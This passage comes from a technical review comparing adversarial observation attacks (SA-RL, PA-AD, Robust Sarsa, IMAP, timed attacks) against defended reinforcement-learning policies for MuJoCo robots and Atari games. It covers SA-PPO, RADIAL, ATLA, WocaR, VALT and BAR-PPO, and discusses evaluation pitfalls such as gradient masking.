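### SA-PPO against trained attackers

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues attacked SA-PPO policies with SA-RL, and Sun and colleagues later added PA-AD at the same budgets. The figures in brackets below are the share of the natural return that each attack removed. A negative share means the return rose under attack.

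| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,705 | 4,487 | 3,632 | 4,292 |
| Random noise | 2,710 (27%) | 4,867 (−8%) | 3,619 (0%) | 4,986 (−16%) |
| Critic attack | 3,789 (−2%) | 4,875 (−9%) | 3,589 (1%) | 4,805 (−12%) |
| Snooping | 2,509 (32%) | 3,928 (12%) | 3,616 (0%) | 4,079 (5%) |
| Action-difference attack | 2,652 (28%) | 3,668 (18%) | 3,624 (0%) | 4,662 (−9%) |
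| Robust Sarsa | 1,130 (70%) | 3,808 (15%) | 3,283 (10%) | 3,412 (21%) |
| SA-RL | 1,076 (71%) | 2,908 (35%) | 3,028 (17%) | 2,511 (41%) |
| PA-AD | 856 (77%) | 1,042 (77%) | 2,512 (31%) | −1,296 (130%) |

The most striking results were for Ant, whose return rose under noise, the critic attack and the action-difference attack. Robust Sarsa lowered it moderately, but PA-AD pushed it below zero. PA-AD also cut the walker's return to 1,042 points, about what it would earn by standing still for a whole episode.

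The defence still helped. On HalfCheetah, the defended policy kept 69 per cent of its return under PA-AD, while both trained attackers drove the undefended policy's return below zero. But the defended policy's natural return was only half that of the undefended one. On Walker2d, the defence raised the return under PA-AD by just 238 points, from 804 to 1,042.

The Ant policy's increases in return under attack are puzzling. With 50 episodes per result, its gain of 694 points under noise is too large to be chance. Its natural return may be a poor baseline for judging the other attacks. Robust Sarsa removed 32 per cent of the return under noise, compared with 21 per cent of the natural return. PA-AD removed well over 100 per cent of either.

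### How much wider the gap became

The gap between heuristics and trained attackers was already large on an undefended Ant, but on Walker2d most of it appeared only after the defence. Each cell in the table below gives the share removed by the best heuristic, then by the best trained attacker. The last two columns come from a later test by Li and colleagues, who trained 17 robots with each method and reported the median.

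| Robot | Undefended | SA-PPO | SA-PPO, later test | RADIAL-PPO, later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 75%, 95% | 70%, 77% | 60%, 63% | 60%, 69% |
| Walker2d | 70%, 82% | 18%, 77% | 43%, 80% | 51%, 83% |
| HalfCheetah | 93%, 109% | 10%, 31% | 43%, 70% | 72%, 68% |
| Ant | 95%, 145% | 21%, 130% | 18%, 56% | 17%, 46% |

On Hopper, the gap shrank because Robust Sarsa still severely damaged the defended robot's performance. The gap grew from 12 points to 59 on Walker2d, and from 50 points to about 110 on Ant. A defence can therefore greatly reduce the damage from heuristic attacks while protecting much less against the worst case.

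The walker's 59-point gap is probably too large, however. The 2020 and 2021 papers report the same natural return and standard deviation for the SA-PPO walker, so they almost certainly tested the same robot. In 2020, Robust Sarsa cut its return to 2,168 and the hybrid attack cut it to 2,076. In 2021, Robust Sarsa cut it only to 3,808, and even SA-RL, at 2,908, did less damage than the 2020 heuristics. If the hybrid attack's result is used as the best heuristic result, the gap between heuristics and trained attackers falls to 23 points.

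The 2020 paper had no SA-PPO result for Ant, so a similar check isn't possible. The later test supports a large but less extreme gap on that robot. The median SA-PPO Ant policy still earned 2,355 under PA-AD, while the undefended one fell to −3,107. The −1,296 may therefore come from an unusually vulnerable Ant policy or an unusually successful attacker.

Trained attackers didn't always do more damage than heuristics. The RADIAL-PPO HalfCheetah policy scored 1,327 points under the Robust Sarsa heuristic, compared with 1,522 under the trained attacker SA-RL and 1,968 under PA-AD, which is also trained. The difference between Robust Sarsa and SA-RL could be chance, but PA-AD clearly did less damage than Robust Sarsa.

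### Policies trained on gradient attacks

Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that training robots against the critic attack gave them little protection. They tested each defence against noise, four heuristic attacks and SA-RL, and reported the lowest return across these attacks.

| Robot | Undefended: natural | Undefended: lowest | Critic-trained: natural | Critic-trained: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
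| Hopper | 3,167 | 636 | 2,755 | 291 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 1,086 | 4,058 | 733 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | −660 | 5,241 | 447 |
| Ant | 5,687 | −872 | 3,469 | −672 |

On Hopper and Walker2d, the critic-trained policy did worse in the worst case than the undefended one. Its natural return was also lower on all four robots.

Heuristics alone had exposed this weakness in 2020. Under the strongest heuristic, an undefended Hopper policy trained with DDPG scored 606 points. The score was only 41 if the critic attack had been active for half of the training steps, and 24 if it had been active for all of them. With PPO, the same kind of training ruined the policy even without an attack at test time. Hopper's natural return fell to 174 when half the training steps were under attack and to 6 when all of them were. The PPO training used the weak version of the critic attack, which searches for a low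 V(ŝ).

Training on gradient attacks partly protected the A2C victims that Sun and colleagues trained for the Atari game BankHeist. With a budget of 3/255, PA-AD cut an undefended victim's score by 77 per cent. It cut the score by 45 per cent for a victim trained against MinBest and by 46 per cent for one trained against the action-difference attack. Those two victims lost only 14 and 7 per cent, respectively, to the attacks they had trained against. Testing them with only those attacks would have missed most of the remaining damage.

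### Defended Atari victims

Sun and colleagues also attacked victim policies released by the developers of SA-DQN and RADIAL. Every attack except random noise, including PA-AD, used a 30-step PGD search, so a longer search doesn't explain differences between the objectives. The scores are averages over 50 episodes.

| Victim and game | ε | Natural | Random | MinBest | MinBest with momentum | MinQ | MaxDiff | PA-AD |
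|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN, RoadRunner | 1/255 | 46,440 | 45,032 | 40,422 | 43,856 | 42,790 | 45,946 | 38,652 |
| SA-DQN, BankHeist | 1/255 | 1,237 | 1,236 | 1,235 | 1,233 | 1,237 | 1,236 | 1,237 |
| RADIAL-DQN, RoadRunner | 3/255 | 39,102 | 23,766 | 9,808 | 35,598 | 39,866 | 18,994 | 1,366 |
| RADIAL-DQN, BankHeist | 3/255 | 1,060 | 1,011 | 801 | 460 | 842 | 1,023 | 397 |
| RADIAL-A3C, RoadRunner | 3/255 | 30,854 | 30,690 | 30,198 | 29,936 | 29,988 | 31,170 | 29,768 |
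| RADIAL-A3C, BankHeist | 3/255 | 847 | 848 | 644 | 822 | 842 | 834 | 620 |

PA-AD clearly beat the best heuristic in only one row. It left RADIAL-DQN with 1,366 points in RoadRunner, while MinBest left it with 9,808. MinBest still removed 75 per cent of the score, so a tester using it would have found the weakness, but one relying on MinQ or the momentum attack would have missed most of it. At the smaller budget of 1/255, none of the attacks clearly damaged RADIAL-DQN.

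Two of the MinQ results need caution. Like A2C, A3C doesn't provide Q-values, yet the paper reports a MinQ score for RADIAL-A3C. In BankHeist, that score and its standard deviation are identical to RADIAL-DQN's, so one of the two results may be a copying error.

SA-DQN had an action certification rate of 98.4 per cent in BankHeist. Even a trained attacker can't change a certified action. Zhang and colleagues certified every action in Pong and Freeway at this budget, so even an attacker that plans ahead can't change the victim's behaviour in those games.

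An uncertified action isn't necessarily easy to change. In RoadRunner, Zhang and colleagues certified only 47.5 per cent of SA-DQN's actions, but PA-AD reduced SA-DQN's score by 17 per cent. In the same game, RADIAL-A3C lost less than 4 per cent at three times the budget, which could be due to chance. But its natural score was lower than that of either DQN victim.

These victims also played simplified games, in which they received a single frame instead of four and SA-DQN had at most six actions instead of 18. In BankHeist with the usual settings, an A2C victim trained with the smoothness penalty lost 37 per cent of its reward to PA-AD at 3/255 and 24 per cent to MinBest.

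These results apply only to perturbations within ε. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, made larger but natural-looking changes to Atari frames without using the policy. Rotating the picture by 1.4 degrees cut the average BankHeist score to 2 points. Victims trained with the smoothness penalty or RADIAL were more vulnerable to several such changes than ordinarily trained victims. This is consistent with the certificates, because a slight rotation can change pixels along an object's edge by far more than ε.

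### Small errors that add up

The evidence suggests that damage to SA-PPO builds up mainly over many steps. The policy reacts little to any single false reading, but a trained attacker learns to choose readings whose small effects add up.

A simple controller shows how this can happen. It tries to keep a body upright by correcting a fraction k of the lean it observes. If the true lean is x and the attacker adds an error e of at most ε, the next lean is

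x − k(x + e).

One false reading moves the body by up to ε/2 when k = 0.5 but only ε/50 when k = 0.02, so the controller with k = 0.02 would do much better on a smoothness test. If the attacker uses the full error but picks its sign at random at every step, the typical lean is about 0.58ε with k = 0.5 and 0.10ε with k = 0.02.

Now suppose the attacker adds the same error to every observation. Both controllers end up leaning by the full ε, because they stop correcting only when the observed lean is zero. The smoother controller takes longer, reaching half of ε after 35 steps instead of one. It barely reacts to any lean it observes, true or false, so it is also slow to undo the damage.

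The action-difference attack would do poorly here. An error of +ε changes the correction by as much as −ε does, so random noise in the attack's search determines the sign at each step, and the effects mostly cancel. The results for SA-PPO on HalfCheetah and Ant were similar, in that the attack did not reduce the reward. A real robot is much more complicated, and a modest lean can also make it fall.

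The results for PA-AD fit this explanation. Like the action-difference attack, it uses the victim's gradients, but it also plans ahead. On Ant, the action-difference attack raised the return to 4,662, while PA-AD lowered it to −1,296. Making the network smoother doesn't solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues raised κ to 1.0 on Hopper, the natural return dropped to 1,436, and no value of κ matched the worst-case return of policies trained against a learned attacker.

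### Misleading critics

An attack with an accurate critic would do better in the controller example. Once the body leans to one side, the critic would rate a further push in that direction as the worst action, so the attack would keep adding the same error to the observations. Robust Sarsa's weak results on SA-PPO therefore need another explanation, and a poor critic is a likely one. What appears to be the same walker scored 2,168 points under Robust Sarsa in one paper and 3,808 in the other.

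The failure of the ordinary critic attack says even less about these robots, because PPO's critics are poorly suited to it.

MinQ may have failed against RADIAL-DQN in RoadRunner because it pushes the victim towards the action the victim rates lowest. If no permitted perturbation can cause that action, the victim may keep acting as it did before. MinBest only needs to make the victim choose a different action, and PA-AD can learn which harmful actions the permitted perturbations can cause. The victim's Q-values could also be wrong. Korkmaz cites separate work that found inaccurate and inconsistent Q-values in adversarially trained policies.

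Misleading critics can't be the whole explanation, because the action-difference attack uses no critic and also missed most of the damage on Walker2d and Ant.

### Masked gradients

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines gradient masking as a condition in which a network's gradients aren't useful for finding damaging perturbations. Gradient attacks then fail even though such perturbations exist. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists several checks for masking. If there is none, gradient attacks should beat gradient-free ones, and the damage should grow with more iterations and a larger budget. Both papers come from outside reinforcement learning.

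SA-PPO fails one version of this check. Snooping, which computed its perturbations on an imitator, left the defended Ant with 4,079 points, while the action-difference attack, which used the victim's own network, left it with 4,662. On the undefended Ant, the action-difference attack did far more damage than Snooping. This reversal could be a sign of masking, but both attacks maximise the change in actions rather than the loss of reward, so the attack that finds larger changes may not reduce reward more.

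The evidence against masking is stronger for SA-PPO. PA-AD, which uses the victim's gradients, did the most damage to all four robots, so those gradients must still be useful. The training method also makes masking unlikely, because the convex relaxation bounds the effect of every permitted observation, whether or not a gradient search could find it. A network can't lower that bound just by making its gradients uninformative.

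The evidence on RADIAL is less clear. Random noise did more damage to RADIAL-DQN in RoadRunner than MinQ or the momentum attack, but plain MinBest, using gradients from the same network, did far more. In tests by Li and colleagues, the gradient-free SA-RL beat PA-AD against RADIAL-PPO on all four robots, although PA-AD had been stronger against undefended policies on Walker2d and Ant. Masking could explain this change, but so could poorly trained PA-AD attackers.

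Comparing returns over whole episodes can't settle the question, because the attacks differ in their objectives and planning as well as in their use of gradients. A direct test would compare PGD with a search that uses only the network's outputs, giving both the same individual observations and the same objective. If the search without gradients regularly found more damaging perturbations, that would be good evidence of masking.

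## Do defences designed around trained attackers hold?

SA-PPO and RADIAL limit how much a false observation can change the victim's output, but PA-AD still severely reduced the return of some policies trained with them. Other defences train the victim against a trained attacker, or estimate the damage one could do. Policies trained in these ways usually keep far more of their return under attack, but several lost much of it to an attacker that wasn't used in training.

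### Taking turns

Zhang and colleagues introduced ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) in 2021, in the same paper as SA-RL. In each round of ATLA, the victim acts for a batch of steps on observations perturbed by a fixed SA-RL attacker, and PPO updates the victim. Then the victim stays fixed while PPO updates the attacker on a new batch. Once the victim copes with one kind of perturbation, that kind earns the attacker little reward, so later updates favour other kinds.

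The victim has the harder problem, because a perturbed observation could have come from many different true states. Earlier observations can help narrow down the possibilities, as they did for the controller with memory in the gridworld. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave some victims an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network. The strongest version of this defence also uses a smoothness penalty like SA-PPO's.

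On Ant, the LSTM and the penalty together mattered more than the alternation. The lowest return across noise, four heuristics and SA-RL was −872 for the undefended policy and 33 with ATLA alone. Adding the LSTM raised it to 716, and adding the penalty too raised it to 3,765. SA-PPO, which has the penalty but no alternation or memory, reached 2,511. The paper's text says plain ATLA beats SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but its table shows SA-PPO ahead on both, by 1,076 to 976 and 2,908 to 2,213.

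More training didn't always make the victim more robust. On Hopper, the strongest version earned 3,181 points under Robust Sarsa after 80 per cent of its training, but only 2,244 at the end.

### Prepared for one attacker

The strongest ATLA agent on Ant lost 23 per cent of its return under the Robust Sarsa attack and 30 per cent under SA-RL. It lost 96 per cent under PA-AD, which left it with 220 points. Sun and colleagues then used ATLA's alternating training with PA-AD as the attacker and called the result PA-ATLA. The table compares PA-ATLA with the strongest version of ATLA.

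| Robot | Defence | Natural | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | ATLA | 3,291 | 2,244 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| Hopper | PA-ATLA | 3,449 | 3,002 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| Walker2d | ATLA | 3,842 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | PA-ATLA | 4,178 | 3,966 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | ATLA | 6,157 | 4,806 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
| HalfCheetah | PA-ATLA | 6,289 | 5,226 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
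| Ant | ATLA | 5,359 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Ant | PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

PA-ATLA raised the return under PA-AD by more than 1,000 points on every robot. Under SA-RL, it did slightly worse than ATLA on all four. Each of those four differences is only about twice its standard error, but their consistency suggests that agents adapt to the attacker they trained with.

Hopper is the clearest case. PA-AD does more damage than SA-RL to an undefended Hopper agent but less to the PA-ATLA agent, which scored 2,521 points under PA-AD and 1,529 under SA-RL. Testing the PA-ATLA agent only with PA-AD would overestimate its worst-case score by at least about 1,000 points.

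A later test supports the Hopper result but not PA-ATLA's general advantage. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) trained new agents with ATLA and PA-ATLA. SA-RL again harmed the PA-ATLA Hopper agent more than PA-AD did, reducing its return to 1,020 rather than 1,530. But PA-ATLA's lowest return was higher than ATLA's only on Ant (2,700 versus 2,408). The ATLA agent that fell to 220 may therefore have been unusually vulnerable.

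### Where Robust Sarsa beat SA-RL

The full results in the ATLA paper cover 28 victim policies, from seven training methods on four robots. Robust Sarsa, a heuristic attack, did more damage than SA-RL to five of these policies, four of which were trained with ATLA.

| Victim | Natural | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, LSTM without a defence | 2,785 | 1,259 | 1,523 |
| Walker2d, ATLA with LSTM | 3,920 | 3,219 | 3,463 |
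| Walker2d, ATLA with LSTM and penalty | 3,842 | 3,239 | 3,663 |
| HalfCheetah, plain ATLA | 5,417 | 2,170 | 2,709 |
| HalfCheetah, ATLA with LSTM and penalty | 6,157 | 4,806 | 5,058 |

Chance could explain some of these results. With 50 episodes per attack, only the gap on Walker2d with LSTM and penalty is clearly more than twice its standard error. However, SA-RL had at least three times as many attempts as Robust Sarsa.

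One likely reason is that ATLA agents had trained against SA-RL attackers. The attackers in the final test were probably similar to those from training, because Zhang and colleagues chose the test attackers' learning rates from a range of 0.3 to 3 times the training values. Robust Sarsa computes its perturbations from a critic and the victim's gradients, so the agents were less prepared for them.

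Memory is a second possible explanation. Four of the five victims have an LSTM, and an attacker facing one has to learn how false readings affect what the victim remembers. The data can't separate the two explanations, because three of the four ATLA victims also have an LSTM. The choice of victims is a less likely cause, since testing the agent of median robustness shouldn't favour Robust Sarsa much.

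SA-RL attacks on the plain ATLA HalfCheetah agent produced nearly the same return in every episode, with a standard deviation of 80. Under Robust Sarsa, the standard deviation was 2,097, almost as large as the mean, so some episodes must have had far lower returns than any under SA-RL.

Robust Sarsa's wins don't mean that it found the worst case. When Sun and colleagues later attacked two of the five victims with PA-AD, the Walker2d agent fell to 1,224 and the HalfCheetah agent to 2,576. The trained attacker that Robust Sarsa beat had therefore missed most of the possible damage.

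### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, proposed WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), which needs no attacker during training. It trains a second critic to estimate what each action is worth if the victim will be under attack from the next step on. The critic's target for action a in state s is

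r + γ min Q(s′, a′),

where the minimum runs over every action a′ that a permitted observation of s′ could make the victim take. A convex relaxation supplies this set of actions. It may include some that no real perturbation can cause, so in theory the estimate is at or below the true worst case. ATLA can err in the other direction, since a poorly trained attacker makes the victim look safer than it is.

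In the earlier two-step example, an ordinary critic values moving on to s2 at 8 points, but under continued attack s2 is worth −2, less than the 1 point for leaving. A victim trained with the worst-case critic would therefore learn to leave, and no attack in s2 could then hurt it.

WocaR combines this estimate with the usual training objective and a smoothness penalty. The penalty counts more in states where the choice of action matters more, with the weight

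w(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a).

In the made-up Pong example, the weight is 0.8 − (−0.5) = 1.3. It would be close to zero when the ball is far away, because every move is then worth about the same.

WocaR helped on Atari but did not fully protect agents against trained attackers. In BankHeist, with an attack budget of 3/255, the WocaR agent scored 1,220 undisturbed, 1,045 under the gradient heuristic MinBest and 754 under the trained attacker PA-AD. Agents trained with SA-DQN or RADIAL scored only about 500 under PA-AD.

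In the same tests, a heuristic attack, ten-step PGD, beat PA-AD against the undefended DQN in all four games. PGD reduced the DQN's scores to −21 in Pong and zero in Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner, while PA-AD reduced them to −19, 4.7, 102 and 203 respectively.

The evidence for WocaR on robots is inconsistent. The table gives the lowest return under any attack in two later studies, one by Nakanishi and colleagues and one by Li and colleagues. Both groups trained several agents and reported results for the median one.

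| Robot | Nakanishi and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,575 | 1,171 |
| Walker2d | 3,791 | 1,064 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,566 | 2,270 |
| Ant | −637 | 1,830 |

The Walker2d agent looks very robust in one study and fragile in the other, and for Ant the difference is reversed. These differences are so large that neither study alone is a good guide to how well WocaR works.

### An attacker that explores

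A defence may also look strong because the attacker explored poorly. SA-RL tries random variations on its current perturbations, so it may never find a failure that takes many coordinated steps to cause. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, addressed this with IMAP (intrinsically motivated adversarial policy). IMAP is a black-box attacker like SA-RL, but it earns a bonus for exploring. It maximises

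−J(victim) + τB,

where J(victim) is the victim's expected reward, B is the bonus and τ is its weight. For J(victim), Zheng and colleagues use a simple signal of whether the victim succeeds at its task, because an outsider may not know the reward formula from training.

They tested four bonuses. Below, d(s) is how often the victim visits state s under the current attacker, and ρ(s) is the sum of those frequencies over all attackers so far.

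- State coverage, −Σ d(s) ln d(s), is largest when the victim's visits spread evenly over many states.
- Policy coverage, −Σ ρ(s) ln ρ(s), favours states that the victim has rarely visited under any earlier attacker.
- Risk, −Σ d(s)‖s − s*‖, favours keeping the victim close to a chosen state s*. Zheng and colleagues chose the victim's starting state.
- Divergence, Σ d(s) D_KL(attacker ‖ imitator), favours attackers that behave differently from an imitator trained to copy their predecessors.

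A bonus can also distract the attacker from doing damage. An optional rule starts τ at 1, lowers it when an update makes the attack less effective, and raises it again, up to 1, when the attack improves.

In the four standard robot tasks, where the robot earns reward at every step, the best of the four IMAP attackers beat SA-RL against 15 of 22 victims. That comparison gives IMAP four attempts to SA-RL's one, so it is fairer to compare SA-RL with IMAP's policy-coverage attacker alone. Averaged over each robot's victims, return was 12 per cent lower under this attacker than under SA-RL on Hopper and Walker2d, but only 1 to 2 per cent lower on HalfCheetah and Ant.

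IMAP cut the return of WocaR agents by 54 per cent on Hopper, 34 per cent on Walker2d and 38 per cent on HalfCheetah. SA-RL cut the same returns by 49, 31 and 29 per cent, so IMAP's exploration accounts for only a small part of the damage. WocaR's walker had learned to keep its body low, but IMAP made it lean forward and fall.

These returns may not be comparable with those in the earlier tables. Zheng and colleagues report a return of exactly 0 for the undefended HalfCheetah under SA-RL, with no variation between episodes, whereas Zhang and colleagues reported −660. The usual reward formula would almost never give exactly 0.

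Exploration helped the attacker much more in nine tasks with sparse rewards, where the victim is rewarded only for reaching a goal, such as a distant line. Victims averaged 0.97 without an attack, 0.40 under SA-RL and 0.28 under policy coverage. Picking the best bonus for each task and adding the rule for τ lowered the average to 0.21.

The clearest gain was on the sparse version of Walker2d, where SA-RL left the victim with a score of 0.85 and the risk bonus reduced it to −0.04 after a tenth of the training budget. The same bonus had almost no effect on sparse HalfCheetah, where the victim kept its full score of 0.98. An attacker trained with a bonus that works well against one victim may therefore fail to find another victim's weakness.

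### When the training attacker is too strong

Training a victim against the strongest possible attacker can make it worse at its task. Li and colleagues trained PPO robots this way, without a smoothness penalty or memory, and called the method ARPO (adversarially robust policy optimisation). On all four robots, the worst attack removed a smaller share of the return than it did with ordinary PPO, but the return without an attack was lower. On Ant, it was 1,709, compared with 5,381 for ordinary PPO.

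Li and colleagues attribute this to how the attacker changes the training objective. Ordinary training improves a policy in small steps that each raise its return. If the policies along the way are fragile, a strong attacker makes their returns fall sharply, so a robust but mediocre policy can't improve without first getting worse. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, about a third of starting policies got stuck at a poor solution.

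The proposed remedy, BAR-PPO, trains against the weaker action-difference attack, which ignores rewards, and mixes in some training without an attack. The table compares it with ARPO and WocaR over 50 episodes.

| Robot | Defence | Natural | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | ARPO | 2,101 | 1,001 | 1,032 | 1,799 |
| Hopper | WocaR | 3,629 | 1,171 | 1,452 | 2,124 |
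| Hopper | BAR-PPO | 3,684 | 1,340 | 1,728 | 1,908 |
| Walker2d | ARPO | 2,095 | 1,360 | 1,270 | 1,460 |
| Walker2d | WocaR | 4,226 | 3,358 | 2,385 | 1,064 |
| Walker2d | BAR-PPO | 4,732 | 4,646 | 4,285 | 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | ARPO | 1,412 | 1,230 | 1,079 | 1,216 |
| HalfCheetah | WocaR | 4,723 | 3,302 | 2,270 | 2,498 |
| HalfCheetah | BAR-PPO | 4,837 | 4,265 | 3,894 | 3,181 |
| Ant | ARPO | 1,709 | 1,661 | 1,648 | 1,675 |
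| Ant | WocaR | 4,069 | 3,176 | 1,868 | 1,830 |
| Ant | BAR-PPO | 5,024 | 4,171 | 3,367 | 2,825 |

BAR-PPO had the highest worst-case return of the three on every robot. So a defence trained only against a heuristic can resist trained attackers fairly well, even though training on the critic attack had given robots little protection. PA-AD still cut BAR-PPO's return by more than 40 per cent on Walker2d and Ant.

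On Hopper, Robust Sarsa did more damage to BAR-PPO than either trained attacker. It beat SA-RL by 388 points, a gap far too large to be explained by chance variation between episodes, so this win for the heuristic is more certain than most of those in the ATLA paper.

### Using the victim's own critic

ATLA also makes it hard to reuse old experience, because the attacker has to learn from the victim's current behaviour, which changes with each update. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid this with VALT (virtual alternative training), which never trains an attacker by trial and error.

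VALT relies on Russo and Proutiere's result that a false observation's value to the attacker is the negative of the value of the victim's response under continued attack. A critic that estimates the victim's values under attack can therefore also guide the attacker. VALT trains such a critic with SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that reuses stored experience and encourages varied actions.

The simulated attacker is deliberately imperfect. In VALT-SOFT, it shows the victim an observation ŝ with probability proportional to exp(−V(s, ŝ)/α), where V(s, ŝ) is the value of the victim's response to ŝ in state s. A small α concentrates the attack on the most damaging observations, and a large α makes it nearly random. VALT-EPS mixes uniform noise with the worst observation a gradient search finds.

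Nakanishi and colleagues tested five defences over 20 episodes per attack. Each table cell gives the return under the most damaging heuristic, then SA-RL, then PA-AD. For SA-RL and PA-AD, they trained attackers with both PPO and SAC, and the table shows the lower return.

| Defence | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA | 2,158; 1,806; 2,050 | 3,425; 2,359; 2,406 | 4,320; 3,504; 3,795 | 3,825; 2,726; 2,408 |
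| PA-ATLA | 1,301; 1,020; 1,530 | 2,341; 1,765; 1,625 | 4,424; 3,235; 3,901 | 5,034; 2,700; 2,726 |
| WocaR | 1,575; 1,615; 2,786 | 3,791; 4,238; 4,127 | 3,245; 1,895; 1,566 | 4,496; 1,526; −637 |
| VALT-EPS | 3,264; 3,212; 3,255 | 4,777; 4,883; 3,442 | 4,647; 5,216; 5,396 | 1,487; 1,738; 4,585 |
| VALT-SOFT | 2,986; 3,034; 3,031 | 5,327; 5,249; 4,981 | 4,480; 3,584; 4,449 | 2,757; 3,808; 3,684 |

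VALT did very well on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Its Hopper results are largely due to SAC, because an undefended SAC agent's return on Hopper never fell below 2,979 under any attack. On Ant, VALT-SOFT's lowest return was 2,757, about the same as PA-ATLA's and below the 3,196 of a PPO agent with only a smoothness penalty.

A heuristic gave the lowest return against nine of the 40 victims in the study, which included undefended ones and other variants. All nine were defended, and the critic attack was the strongest against seven of them. This makes sense for VALT agents, whose critics, unlike ordinary ones, already account for later attacks.

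The algorithm that trains the attacker can matter even more. A walker trained with a smoothness penalty kept about 4,000 of its 4,323 points against SA-RL and PA-AD attackers trained with PPO, but fewer than 300 when the attackers were trained with SAC. A tester who used only PPO would have considered this walker almost immune.

### Adjusting the attacker to the situation

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi et al., 2026) argues that any fixed attack strength will be too high in some states and too low in others. Its example is a narrow bridge. If there is a safer route, strong attacks near the bridge can teach the agent to take that route instead. If the bridge is the only route, the same attacks make the task impossible, and the agent learns nothing.

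They therefore limit the damage an attack may do in each state. After the attack, the best policy adapted to it must still be able to earn at least

Q_worst + α(Q_normal − Q_worst),

where Q_normal is the best achievable value without an attack and Q_worst is the best achievable value under the strongest one. If these are 10 and −10, then α = 0.3 requires the attack to leave at least −4 within reach. With α = 0 there is no extra limit, while α = 1 requires the full normal value to remain achievable.

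For neural networks, the method chooses the direction and size of each perturbation separately. A critic learns to estimate the agent's expected return at each size, and the attacker uses this estimate to choose the size for the current state. Schott and colleagues report that intermediate values of α produced agents that withstood a wide range of attack strengths while keeping their normal performance. These agents did better than agents trained with a fixed or randomly chosen perturbation limit.

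## What if the attacker may act at only a few moments?

The attacks compared so far can change the victim's observation at every step. *Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) points out that most earlier work assumed changes to every pixel of every frame. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) argues that attacking at every step is easier to detect than attacking at only a few, and that much of the perturbation achieves nothing. In Pong, for example, a wrong move hardly matters while the ball is far from the paddle. The paper doesn't test its attack against a detector, so the gain in stealth is an assumption.

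The attacker now has to choose when to strike as well as how. If bₜ is 1 for a strike at step t and 0 otherwise, the victim observes sₜ + bₜδₜ, where δₜ is the perturbation. The attacker's problem is to

minimise E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …] with b₀ + b₁ + b₂ + … ≤ Γ,

where Γ is the largest number of strikes allowed. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five steps out of 1,000, and each strike changes the states that follow. In practice, attackers therefore decide at each step whether the current moment is worth a strike.

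A limit on strikes can't lower the worst-case return, because an attacker who may strike at every step can also choose not to.

### Rules based on the victim's own estimates

The strategically timed attack by Lin and colleagues uses the victim's confidence to choose the moment. It computes the preference gap

c(s) = max π(a|s) − min π(a|s)

and strikes when c(s) is at least β, a threshold set by the attacker. In the made-up Pong example, the victim moved up with probability 0.60 and down with probability 0.10, so the gap was 0.50. With the ball far away, all three probabilities would be close to one third and the gap close to zero.

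A DQN victim has Q-values instead of probabilities, so the attack converts them with a softmax. This makes the gap depend on the scale of the rewards. The example's Q-values of 0.8, 0.6 and −0.5 give a gap of 0.35. If every reward were ten times as large, a victim that always takes its top-rated action would play the same way, but the gap would be 0.88. The attacker may therefore need a different threshold for each game.

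At each strike, Lin and colleagues tried to make the victim take its least preferred action. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack, an optimisation method from image classification, and changed each pixel by at most 0.007. They tested DQN and A3C victims in five Atari games. On average, striking at 25 per cent of steps lowered the return as much as striking at every step.

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, used the victim's value function V(s) to choose when to attack. Using FGSM with ε = 0.001 against an A3C agent playing Pong, they perturbed a frame only when V(s) exceeded 1.4, because the agent was then likely to be close to scoring. They compared this with perturbing every tenth frame regardless of V(s). Both methods perturbed a similar number of frames per game (about 120 with the value rule and 125 with the fixed schedule), but the value rule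 did much more damage.

In another test, the attacker computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and reused it for the next nine. This did as much damage as computing a new one for every frame. Reuse saves most of the computation but doesn't make the attack stealthier, because it still changes every frame.

A state's value V(s) can be high even when the next action doesn't matter. In Pong, once the victim has hit a shot that its opponent can't reach, V(s) is high whatever the victim does next.

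### Predicting the damage

Both rules ignore what happens after the strike. Lin and colleagues also built an "enchanting" attack that plans ahead to lure the victim to a chosen state. A network predicts the frames that would follow different sequences of actions, and the attacker tries to make the victim take the sequence that ends closest to the target. For targets fewer than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and ChopperCommand, where random enemies made the predictions less accurate.

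Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a different team from the developers of PA-AD, use predictions to choose the moment as well. At each step, their critical point attack does the following:

1. It predicts the state M steps ahead if the victim acts undisturbed.
2. For each possible sequence of N forced actions, it predicts the state M steps ahead if the victim takes those actions and then acts normally again. N is at most M.
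3. It scores the danger of each predicted state with a function T. If a sequence changes the score by more than a threshold Δ, the attacker strikes at the next N steps to force that sequence.

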